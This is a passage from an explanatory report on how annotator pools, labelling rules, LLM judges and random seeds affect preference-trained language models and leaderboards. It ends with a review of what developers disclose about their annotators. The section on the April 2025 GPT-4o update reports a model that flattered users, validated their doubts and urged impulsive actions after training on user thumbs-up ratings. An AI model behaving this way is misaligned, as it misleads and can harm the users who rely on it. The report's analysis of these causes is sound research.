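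$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.55\times0.45}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0098$$

This treats the 10,000 labels as independent evidence, which is a mistake if 50 annotators gave 200 labels each. Someone who likes cautious answers will choose them repeatedly, so their second hundred labels add a lot of information about that person but little about what other people would have chosen.

The clustered bootstrap instead draws 50 annotators with replacement and takes all 200 labels from each one. On average, about 18 of the original 50 are missing from a draw, while others count two or three times. The results vary more because leaving out one cautious person removes 200 labels at once.

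The design effect measures how much the variance grows. If each annotator gives $m$ labels, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two labels from the same annotator, then

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With $m=200$ and an assumed correlation of 0.05, the design effect is $1+199\times0.05=10.95$. The 10,000 labels therefore carry as much information as about 913 independent ones. The margin of error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{10.95}$, from 1.0 to 3.2 points, so the plausible range for the cautious share is 52% to 58% instead of 54% to 56%.

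In this example, a correlation of only 0.05 means that individual annotators' rates of choosing the cautious answer have a standard deviation of 11 points, so about two thirds of annotators would have rates between 44% and 66%. That is a fairly modest spread for a contested question.

Collecting more labels from the same people hardly helps. Doubling each annotator's work to 400 labels raises the effective number only from 913 to 955, and it can never exceed $50/0.05=1{,}000$. Spreading the original 10,000 labels over 100 people raises the effective number to 1,681. At the same correlation, the 40 or so annotators who worked on InstructGPT could supply at most the equivalent of 800 independent labels, however many comparisons they made. Their labels were also clustered by prompt, since a single ranking of nine answers produces 36 pairs.

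The clustered bootstrap requires a dataset that records who gave each label, and it works poorly with only a handful of annotators. It resamples only annotators the developer hired, so it can estimate the effect of recruiting again in the same way but not the effect of recruiting differently.

### How many annotators each item needs

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) measured what goes wrong when researchers ignore this clustering, in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. One of their datasets was DICES, in which the same 123 annotators judged the safety of all 350 chatbot conversations. The team simulated two models by resampling the human ratings, then randomly altered 30% of the second model's ratings. A sound test should show that the first model matches the human ratings better.

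They first ran the test by drawing one set of annotators and using it for every conversation. They then ran it again with a new draw of annotators for each conversation, which breaks the link between ratings from the same person. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a comparison of majority verdicts (the chance of a difference at least this large if the models were equal) was 0.045 with the first method and 0.019 with the second. Ignoring who gave each rating made the evidence look stronger than it was.

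The problem was worse when the models differed less. When the researchers altered only 20% of the second model's ratings, the version that broke the link reached the usual 0.05 threshold with 25,000 ratings, but the version that kept it had not reached the threshold even with 50,000. In a dataset of social media comments that annotators had labelled in batches of 20, keeping the batches together meant the test needed two to five times as many ratings.

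Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, asked how to divide a fixed budget between more items and more annotators per item. On each of the five datasets they simulated, about 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough to compare models on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten annotators per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the customary one, three or five annotators per item are often too few. More items help most if the measure depends only on the majority verdict, and more annotators per item help most if it depends on the spread of opinion. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that even among the rare test sets with many annotators per item, several don't have enough.

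The figure of 1,000 is optimistic, because the simulations in *Forest vs Tree* treat every item's annotators as new people. Three annotators, though, are too few for a close call. Suppose 60% of a pool favours one answer. A panel of three will choose that answer by majority 65% of the time, so two panels drawn separately will disagree 46% of the time. They will still disagree 37% of the time with eleven annotators per panel, and 26% of the time with 25 annotators.

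All of these studies are about evaluating finished models. Training may not need ten annotators per pair, because it can average single labels over many similar pairs. But anyone who retrains a model on different labels and then asks people to judge whether its behaviour has changed faces the same problem.

### Two pools of annotators and one ranking

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared two real draws of annotators. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair of answers in MultiPref. Jha ranked the six models that wrote the answers by win rate, once with the crowdworkers' labels and once with the experts'.

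The two experts on a pair disagreed 50.1% of the time, so a pool of two often has no majority. Jha's main analysis therefore uses only the 2,885 pairs (27.6%) on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The two pools gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs, counting cases where only one pool declared a tie, and named opposite winners on 9.2%, but their rankings were identical. Jha also compared human votes on MT-Bench from the benchmark's authors and recruited experts. On 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the labels differed 30.5% of the time and the winners were opposite 8.5% of the time, but both groups ranked the six models in the same order.

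To use all 10,461 MultiPref pairs, Jha needed a rule for labeling pools whose two annotators disagreed. Under "A, then B, then tie", such a pool is labeled A if either annotator chose A, and B otherwise. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings, is 1 when they are identical. With six models, it falls by about 0.13 for each pair of models that changes order.

| Rule for split pools | Labels differ | Opposite winners | Kendall's tau |
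|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then tie (used for Jha's ranking) | 44.9% | 29.8% | 1.00 |
| No rule, unanimous pools only | 23.6% | 9.2% | 1.00 |
| Always a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 1.00 |
| B, then tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 1.00 |
| A, then tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 0.47 |

The share of opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on which rule is used, a choice few readers of a dataset would notice. Only the last rule changed the ranking, moving four of the six models. Jha attributes this to an imbalance in the data, where B wins 1.78 times as often as A.

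These figures don't establish that experts and crowdworkers judge differently, because there is no comparison with a second draw from the same pool. Suppose everyone, expert or not, picks the more popular answer with a probability of 0.8, and leave ties aside. Two people both pick it with probability 0.64 and both pick the other answer with probability 0.04. Among pairs where both pools are unanimous, the share with opposite winners is then

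$$\frac{2\times0.64\times0.04}{(0.64+0.04)^2} \approx 0.11$$

That is more than the 9.2% Jha found, even with no difference between the pools. Hiring two more crowdworkers might have reversed about as many labels as hiring two experts.

Jha also examined whether the stable ranking was luck. Switching pools moved the six models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The difference between two models' shifts has a standard deviation of 2.6. Two neighbours in the ranking were only 0.8 points apart, and if the shifts follow a normal distribution, they trade places with probability

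$$P\left(Z > \frac{0.8}{2.6}\right) \approx 0.38$$

Jha extends this to longer leaderboards by spreading more models evenly over the same range of about 20 points. Ten models would be 2.2 points apart, so each neighbouring pair would have about a 0.195 probability of swapping. The chance that at least one of the nine pairs swaps is $1-(1-0.195)^9 \approx 0.86$. With twenty models, that chance is over 99.9%.

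The formula gives a 28% chance that at least one of six evenly spaced models moves in the ranking, but about 61% with the real gaps of 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Jha also resampled the items, found that at least one model moved in 28% of resamples, and takes the match with the first figure as support for the formula. However, the chance that some model moves can't be lower than the 38% for the closest pair alone, so the resampling and the formula must be measuring different things. Resampling items probably keeps much of the shift that these particular annotators produced, which happened to leave the order intact, while the formula assumes a new change of pool each time. The 0.86 should be treated as a rough guide, although a crowded leaderboard is easier to disturb than one with wide gaps.

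The study retrained no model. A stable ranking is also weak reassurance about training, which uses the individual labels that changed.

### What moves a judge more than the pool

Jha had three open models judge 2,500 MultiPref pairs each, in both answer orders. The agreement columns below cover only the pairs where the judge's verdict was the same in both orders.

| LLM judge | Agrees with crowdworkers | Agrees with experts | Verdict reversed by swapping the answers |
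|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.8% | 46.9% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 47.9% | 42.7% | 24.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 46.9% | 43.2% | 23.7% |

All three judges agreed more with the crowdworkers, by 4 to 7 points. When pairs with inconsistent verdicts were included, the difference shrank to 2 to 4 points, and for two of the judges it was no longer clearly above zero. Jha first thought that noise in the judges was hiding a larger preference for the crowd's labels, but withdrew that explanation because the least noisy judge had the smallest preference.

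Answer order mattered far more, and so did the output format. When Jha changed only whether a judge returned a structured JSON object or a bare digit, the judge gave the same verdict in both formats on just 47.2% of 500 pairs. Of the changed verdicts that reversed the winner, 146 went from A to B and three from B to A. A developer who labels training data with a judge like this can turn such a bias into noise by randomizing the order of the answers. If one model's answers always come second, the bias carries over into the preferences that a model trained on those labels learns.

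### Removing the most influential votes

Random resampling shows how much a result typically varies. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the worst case, the smallest set of votes whose removal changes which model comes first. Because trying every possible set would take far too long, they estimated how much each vote affects the score gap between two models, dropped the most influential votes, and refitted the Bradley-Terry scores to confirm that the order had changed.

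On Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on pairs of anonymous answers, removing two of 57,477 votes was enough to move GPT-4-1106-preview into first place, ahead of the later GPT-4-0125-preview. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Such upsets strongly affect the scores in a Bradley-Terry fit because the fit gives them a low probability, whereas an expected win barely changes the scores.

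Changing other rankings required removing more votes. It took nine of 49,938 for a version of Chatbot Arena with an LLM judge, and 61 of 24,469 for Search Arena, which compares models that search the web. The MT-Bench ranking based on human votes was the most robust, requiring the removal of 92 of 3,355. Huang and colleagues suggest this may be because MT-Bench uses expert annotators and carefully designed questions. It also ranks only six models, so wider gaps between them could explain much of the difference.

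A fresh set of votes would very rarely differ in such an unlucky way, since there are about 1.65 billion ways to choose two votes out of 57,477. The two leading models were nearly tied, so removing the two votes changed their order but barely changed their scores. Huang and colleagues cite a case study that is closer to ordinary noise, in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

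The analysis still matters for training, because trained models can also have tipping points where labels are almost evenly split. But the most influential labels are much harder to find for these models. Huang and colleagues could check a ranking of 50,000 votes in under three minutes on a laptop, whereas confirming a suspected set of labels for a language model requires retraining it.

### Retraining on the same labels

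In the simplest retraining experiment, only chance varies between runs. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan's *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* gives detailed figures for the ten identically trained reward models mentioned in the first section, whose scores run from 1 to 20.

| Type of prompt | Mean variance of the preferred answer's score | Mean variance of the score gap | Median variance of the score gap |
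|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 1.38 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2 points, but most of that spread raises or lowers the scores of both answers together. Bradley-Terry training depends only on the gap between scores, so it never fixes their overall level. If the two scores varied independently, the variance of the gap would be about twice that of either score, but it is much smaller because the shared movement cancels out.

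The remaining variance is smallest for reasoning and larger for chat and safety. On a typical safety pair, the gap between the two answers' scores has a standard deviation of about 0.9. If a developer used these scores unscaled with beta at 0.1, increasing the gap by 0.9 would multiply the ideal model's odds of giving the preferred answer by about 10,000. Real training stops well short of that, but the choice of reward model could still matter on prompts where the gap is small.

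The ten reward models shared everything except their output layers, according to an earlier version of the paper *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*. The researchers partly trained one model with 2 billion parameters, froze it, and attached ten output layers with 2,048 weights each. They trained all ten layers on the same examples at the same time, so the layers differed mainly in their starting values. Models trained fully separately could disagree more, because the rest of the network would differ too, but longer training might have brought the ten layers closer together.

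The earlier version also contains an unusually large set of repeated training runs. For each of seven combinations of language model and reward source, the researchers trained eighty models with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. In six of these combinations, an LLM judge estimated the range of scores that a diverse population would give a text's aesthetic value. Training drew a random score from that range, so each run used a different sample of simulated opinions.

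The average scores of the eighty finished models had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 100. Each score was an independent draw, so the differences largely averaged out, which wouldn't happen if the same opinionated annotator had scored hundreds of answers. Even so, between 18% and 48% of the runs in each of the seven combinations finished below the starting model, because the gains from training were so small that random variation could cancel them.

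Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) measured seed variation more directly in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback five times with different seeds and five more times with the same seed. Even runs with the same seed diverge a little, because parallel processors round numbers in different orders. The table gives standard deviations on a scale from 0 to 1.

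| What they trained and tested | Different seeds | Same seed |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, average of four benchmarks | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Reward model, average | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| Reward model, safety | 0.036 | 0.006 |
| Reward model, similarly good answers | 0.072 | 0.008 |

For DPO, changing the seed made no more difference than rerunning the same job. The reward models varied much more, especially on safety and on answers of similar quality, where small differences in score matter most. IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, had standard deviations of 0.011 and 0.015 on the four benchmarks.

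Melikidze and colleagues also repeated the step that selects pairs for the training data. Across five repeats, the standard deviation was 0.006 for DPO. For reward models it was 0.011 or 0.025, depending on whether the selection method used random draws. The DPO spread was about twice as large as with fixed data, but the comparison is loose because the fixed data contained different pairs.

These figures can't serve as a baseline for experiments on values, because an LLM judge produced the labels and the four benchmarks mostly test skills such as mathematics and following instructions. In the opinion-mixture study by Liu and colleagues, agreement scores varied several times as much between seeds as the DPO scores did here.

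### Separating the people from the seed

Seed variation, the difference a developer would see after changing only the random seed, is the baseline for any effect of annotators or rubrics. Suppose an agreement score has a seed standard deviation of 2.3 points, the average in the party experiment described earlier. Two runs on identical data would then differ by more than 6.4 points about one time in twenty. If a new annotator pool really shifts the score by five points, a developer needs about five runs per pool to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A two-point shift requires more than twenty runs per pool.

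Averaging over more seeds doesn't remove the variation that comes from which annotators were hired. Suppose two pools of 50 people are recruited in the same way and label as in the bootstrap example. The difference between their shares of cautious labels will have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. In the opinion-mixture study, the model shifted by about 2.5 points for each point of change in the labels. At that rate, the difference between models trained on the two pools would have a standard deviation of nearly 6 points, however many seeds were averaged. An analyst who resampled individual labels would have expected a standard deviation of less than 2 points.

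The effect would probably be smaller in ordinary preference data, but the estimate shows why a study that compares two groups of annotators, such as women and men, also needs to compare random groups of the same size. More seeds can't replace the random groups, because they would only help to measure more precisely the difference between the particular people hired.

No published study appears to have resampled whole annotators and retrained a language model on each draw. InstructGPT's developers came close by leaving out a fifth of their annotators at a time, but they retrained only the reward model. The eighty-run experiments redrew simulated scores one answer at a time, and Melikidze and colleagues redrew pairs while keeping the scores fixed.

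A direct test would train perhaps twenty models on datasets made by redrawing the annotators, and twenty more on the original dataset with different seeds. Subtracting the second group's variance from the first's would estimate the variance due to the people:

$$\text{variance from annotators} \approx \text{variance across redrawn datasets} - \text{variance across seeds}$$

A redrawn dataset contains some people's labels two or three times, and a network may memorise the repeats. Splitting the annotators into random halves avoids this, but results from smaller groups vary more, so the estimate would need correcting for group size. MultiPref, with 227 identified annotators, looks large enough for a first attempt on a small model.

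## What can be learned from models already deployed

Outsiders can't retrain ChatGPT with different annotators, but they can compare its answers before and after an update, give the same prompts to several companies' models, or study the preference datasets that some developers publish. Such comparisons can show that a model's behaviour changed or that many models lean the same way, but seldom that the labels were responsible, because a company that changes its labels usually changes other things in the same release.

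### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, comes closest to a natural experiment. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from usage and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

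The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In effect, OpenAI had added annotators who follow no guidelines and judge answers to their own questions, often about their own lives. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

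Adding a new signal can make a model flatter users more often even if the old signal stays the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a candid one on the primary signal but 0.5 higher on user ratings. With the primary signal alone, beta at 0.1 and equal starting odds, the ideal model flatters 5% of the time. If user ratings receive 40% of the weight, the flattering answer scores $0.6\times(-0.3)+0.4\times0.5=0.02$ higher overall, and the model flatters 55% of the time.

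However, the same update changed how the model used memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and brought in fresher data, among other things. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial individually. It has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence of a broad effect. The ratings may therefore have done little harm without the other changes. The rollback can't test this, because it removed all the changes together. Editing the system prompt also reduced much of the harm without any retraining, which makes the cause harder to identify.

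OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but such trials count thumbs-up ratings among their measures, so this one partly measured the same approval the model had just learned to win. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy, and it launched the update based on the users' reactions.

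To determine the cause, OpenAI would have to publish the weights on its reward signals and the sycophancy scores of models trained with and without each of the three named changes. There are eight combinations, and each would need several seeds. OpenAI says it often tests adjustments independently before combining them, so it may already have some of these models. Showing that the users themselves mattered would take one more comparison, with a model trained on hired annotators' ratings of the same answers instead of the users' ratings.

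### Similar answers from 21 models

Different companies' models hardly differ on some questions of value, so comparing them on those questions may add little evidence about their annotators. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the five-country survey mentioned earlier and the source of the Community Alignment dataset, used 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations. Each participant saw 20 of them and chose among four answers to each. The researchers prepared three of the answers to express different values, and the fourth was a Llama model's default reply.

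Most of the prompts concerned two dimensions derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. The 21 models answered the same prompts freely, and an LLM judge placed their answers on the two dimensions. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of people scored within the models' range, even though the researchers counted everyone at or above the models' lowest score on each dimension as within it.

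Some of the variation among participants is probably noise. If the prompts were divided equally between the dimensions, each participant made about seven relevant choices on each. If participants had picked at random among the three prepared answers, scored 0, 0.5 and 1, their average scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.15 and centre on the middle of the scale, as the real participants' scores did. But random choice can't explain why all 21 models leaned the same way.

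Annotators can't choose a view that none of the candidate answers expresses. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average, and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. A new pool of annotators with strongly traditional values could therefore choose a traditional answer for at most 15 prompts in 100. With two answers per prompt, the limit would be between 8 and 15, depending on how much the traditional answers cluster on a few prompts. So even if retraining on the new pool's labels left the model's values unchanged, the new pool might still disagree sharply with the original one.

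Sampling answers more randomly did not reliably help. Asking one model for contrasting answers, the remedy mentioned earlier, raised the shares to 60% and 53%. It also worked much better in training than sampling from 21 different models.

The models may have acquired their shared lean from annotators with similar outlooks, but it may also have come from pretraining text, example answers written by other models, or developers' guidelines. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. This suggests that the text in each language had an influence, although preference data is mostly in English and may just have affected English answers most. A lean that was present before preference training can't have come from the preference labels, so developers could settle the question by releasing each model's answers to these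 prompts from before and after every training stage, along with the candidate answers that annotators saw.

### Datasets that reward opposite things

Published preference data shows more directly what annotators chose. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven datasets without deciding in advance what to look for. They converted the two answers in each pair to embeddings, subtracted one from the other, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This small network describes each difference using about four of 32 recurring features. A language model then put each feature into words, and a regression estimated how much the feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

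For features general enough to compare across datasets, an LLM judge marked which answer showed the feature more in 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Several features helped an answer in one dataset and hurt it in another. The table combines these results with the separate estimates for refusals.

| Feature of the answer | Helps it win in | Makes it lose in |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmful request | HH-RLHF | LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) |
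| Flippant jokes | Reddit, LMArena | HH-RLHF |
| Informal tone | Reddit, LMArena | PRISM |
| Critical stance that stresses harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |

Refusing lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points in LMArena, while complying with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix such datasets. For refusals, this is like combining two groups of annotators with opposite opinions, in proportion to the amount of data from each. Choosing how much of each dataset to use can therefore affect which group's values the model learns.

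The signs may be opposite for reasons other than a difference in people's values. LMArena users write their own requests and presumably want them fulfilled, whereas some of Anthropic's annotators were told to judge harmlessness. The answers they compared also differed. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability lost 34 points, even though 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to penalise sustainability where it is relevant.

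To separate the effects of the annotators from those of the setting, dataset owners would have to release their instructions and anonymous annotator identifiers, and have both pools label the same pairs under both sets of instructions. Community Alignment already has identifiers, so Movva and colleagues could compare people doing the same task. Annotators differed most, by a wide margin, in whether they preferred paragraphs to bullet points. Most preferred bullet points, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. This fits the earlier evidence that annotators disagree mostly about style.

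The researchers also changed some labels and retrained a reward model with 3 billion parameters. They took up to 1,000 LMArena pairs that most strongly showed the refusal feature and relabeled the refusal as the preferred response. Users had typically chosen unsafe content in these pairs. With 1,000 labels reversed, accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Scores on other skills barely changed. The researchers did not train a language model with the altered reward model, but the result shows how much a modest number of labels can matter when they all concern one kind of request.

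### Did "delve" come from annotators' dialects?

The best-known claim about annotators' influence concerns words that chatbots overuse. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that ChatGPT-3.5 overused and that had suddenly become common in biomedical abstracts, where "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words between 2020 and 2024. One popular explanation is that AI companies hire annotators in Africa, and that such words are more common in varieties of English spoken there, such as Nigerian English.

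Juzek and Ward checked the dialect theory against the International Corpus of English, which has samples from many countries, and did not find the words especially common in any variety. The check is weak because most of the samples contain only about a million words. In a larger collection of news and transcripts, "delve" appears 2.2 times per million words. At that rate, a million-word sample would contain four or more examples by chance nearly one time in five, so a dialect that used the word twice as often would be hard to detect. The dialect theory remains a guess that this evidence doesn't support but can't rule out.

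Two experiments tested whether people prefer text with words that language models overuse, such as "delve". One, with 201 people in India, was inconclusive. Participants tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated it with ChatGPT. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) reports an experiment with 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used. 90% of the participants were in Africa. They compared pairs of abstracts on the same topic and of similar length. One abstract in each pair had many of the words that Llama's chat version uses more than its base model, and the other had few. Participants chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

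The researchers called this preference highly significant, but their main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and items, but they reported whether its estimate differed significantly from zero, not from the one half expected by chance. The model's figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a preference of 2.4 points has a p-value of about 0.13. Participants chose the abstract with more of the listed words only 46.6% of the time when that abstract contained "nuanced", the word whose use rose most between Llama's base and chat versions.

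The study had no comparison group from Britain or the United States, so even a firm preference would not have shown that dialect was the cause. Juzek and Ward list age, location, dialect and the task itself as explanations still to be tested. Hurried annotators, for instance, may treat impressive words as a sign of quality. The experiment could not easily detect this, because the researchers excluded 46.8% of participants, mostly for failing attention checks.

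Some of the overuse begins before any annotator is involved. In *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026) had base and chat versions of six open models continue 42,000 abstracts, and counted how many 50-word stretches contained each word. "Suggest" was about as overused in the base models (9.6 points above the human rate) as in the chat versions (9.3 points). "Furthermore" was 7.7 points above the human rate in the chat versions, and almost all of that excess arose after the base stage.

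Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026) report in *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias* that all six model families shifted their vocabulary between the two stages. They acknowledge that their measure can't separate the effects of training on example answers from those of training on preferences. They also found a general drift towards words of French or Latin origin, such as "enhance", which they tentatively interpret as a move towards prestigious language. Speakers of any dialect could have a preference for formal writing.

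Other languages show a similar pattern. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared GPT-4.1's writing with human news text and found that the model overused a verb meaning something like "emphasize" in 24 of the languages, according to *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026). The preference could still have come from English-speaking annotators, because a model could carry a preference learned in English into other languages.

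OpenAI has published no base model for GPT-4 or its successors, so outsiders can't even compare ChatGPT with its base model. Testing the dialect theory would require OpenAI to release outputs from before and after each training stage, and preference labels with each annotator's country and first language. If Nigerian and American annotators had judged the same pairs, anyone could then check whether the Nigerians chose answers with "delve" more often. Juzek and colleagues suggest examining the training data of OLMo, a model family whose developer has published all of it.

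### A verbal habit traced from the inside

Using its own records, OpenAI reports in *Where the goblins came from* (2026) that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

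OpenAI compared training outputs for the same tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to outputs containing either word. As the model used these words more under the Nerdy instructions, its use of them without those instructions rose by nearly the same proportion. Creature words also appeared in the example answers used to train GPT-5.5. That model mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy option. An outsider studying only GPT-5.5 would have had no reason to suspect that a personality setting was involved.

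This explanation involves no dialect, and the evidence for it is much better than the evidence for "delve". It still doesn't come from a controlled experiment, because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data together, and reports no run that changed only the reward. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the reward came from people's preferences or from an LLM judge with a rubric. To show whether different annotators or different wording would have prevented the goblins, the company would have to disclose the source of the reward, change only that source and retrain.

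## What developers would have to report

OpenAI could trace the goblins because it had its own training records. Outsiders have only what a company publishes, and companies now publish much less about their annotators than they did in 2022.

### What companies disclose now

In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the public documents of six model families for answers to ten questions, such as who chose the model's objectives and how the developer hired its annotators. For eight documents, the table gives the findings on annotators and their instructions.

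| Model or dataset | Annotators | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | About 40 contractors; screening and demographics described | Final version published |
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 2022 | US crowdworkers; selection and demographics described | Excerpts and screenshots |
| Llama 2, 2023 | Screening tests for people who wrote example answers; no numbers or demographics | Summarised |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Nothing new | Brief reference to InstructGPT's procedure |
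| Gemini 1, 2023 | General statements about diversity and good practice | None |
| Qwen 2.5, 2025 | Nothing | Six criteria, with a short paragraph on each |
| Claude 4, 2025 | Outside platforms engage and manage them | None for annotators; constitution published separately |
| GPT-5, 2025 | Nothing | None |

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank cite this audit to support the claim that major developers almost stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. The claim is right about backgrounds, but Meta still described some of its screening tests in 2023.

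Chalkidis doesn't rule out commercial secrecy as a reason developers publish little about annotation, but gives more weight to three others: developers now write mostly about reasoning and agents, their annotation methods may have changed little, and AI-generated data has replaced much of the human data. The shift to AI-generated data is a reason to publish more about LLM judges. Anthropic publishes its constitution, but the text alone doesn't determine the labels, since the three models that Gaebler and colleagues tested weighted its criteria differently.

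*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a yearly scorecard, rated 13 companies on 100 indicators. Three of these concern new human-generated data: its main sources, the instructions people received, and their pay, location and labour protections. None of the indicators covers how often annotators agreed, and neither do Chalkidis's ten questions.

Companies disclose more about the behaviour they want than about the data that produces it. On average, they met 67% of the indicators on their policies for model behaviour and 31% of those on acquiring data. OpenAI met three of the four behaviour indicators and one of the twelve data indicators. Anthropic met all four behaviour indicators and three of the data indicators.

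In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of the drop comes from a harder test, since 55 of the indicators were new and the researchers had tightened several others. Companies also cooperated less, with 30% of those contacted agreeing to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

Academic papers describe their annotators more often, but they leave out much of what readers need to judge the labels. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers at the main language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2025. The papers reported how annotators were recruited for 90.4% of tasks and released the guidelines for 34.1%, but for only 18.7% did they report whether annotators were trained. These rates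 may overstate reporting across the field, because the researchers searched for papers that mention annotation prominently.

The same conferences introduced a reporting checklist in 2022. Reporting had been improving before then, but the trend flattened afterwards. Other things changed in those years too, so the checklist may have helped somewhat, but the result gives little reason to hope that a voluntary list will be enough.

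### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them in a technical file, which regulators can request but the public can't. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, and penalties for breaching it followed a year later. Under Annex XI of the Act, the file must describe how the developer obtained, selected and filtered the training data. For models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, it must also describe alignment and fine-tuning. The annex doesn't specifically mention annotators, their instructions or how much they agree.

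The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, whether or not they have signed the accompanying Code of Practice. The code encourages signatories to consider publishing more of their documentation. Seven of the 13 companies had signed it in full by the time Wan and colleagues finished their report. Wan and colleagues expected the summaries to improve disclosure about training data. A developer could presumably comply with all this and still leave readers unable to tell how much its model depends on who labelled the data.

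### Level one: describe how the labels were made

To show how sensitive a model is to its labelling, developers would have to describe how the data was labelled, measure how stable the labels are, and include a table showing how the model changes when the labelling changes.

Existing templates cover much of the description. In a datasheet, a format Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, a dataset's creators explain why and how they collected it, how they cleaned and labelled it, and who maintains it. Data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed the same year, describe the language varieties in a dataset and the demographics of its speakers and annotators. A developer could use either template for preference data with few changes.

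The developer should also say whom the annotators are supposed to represent. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank recommend doing what survey researchers do, which is defining the target population, setting quotas for its main groups, recruiting through several channels and reweighting the results if some groups are still too small. Without a stated target, nobody can judge whether a pool of young graduates in two countries is a good sample.

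Developers would have to publish every version of their labeling instructions and record which version applied to each label. OpenAI's researchers kept revising their instructions while they built InstructGPT but published only the final version, so readers can't tell which instructions applied to which labels. With a full record, anyone could check whether labelers' verdicts changed when the wording changed. The check would be rough, because the prompts and staff may have changed at the same time, but it would take almost no effort.

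The exact question annotators are asked matters as much as the guidelines. For its harmlessness data, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and then choose the *more* harmful answer, so a choice in that data means the opposite of a choice in the helpfulness data. Anthropic also let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" largely as they saw fit. Reporting only that the company collected preferences would leave out both facts.

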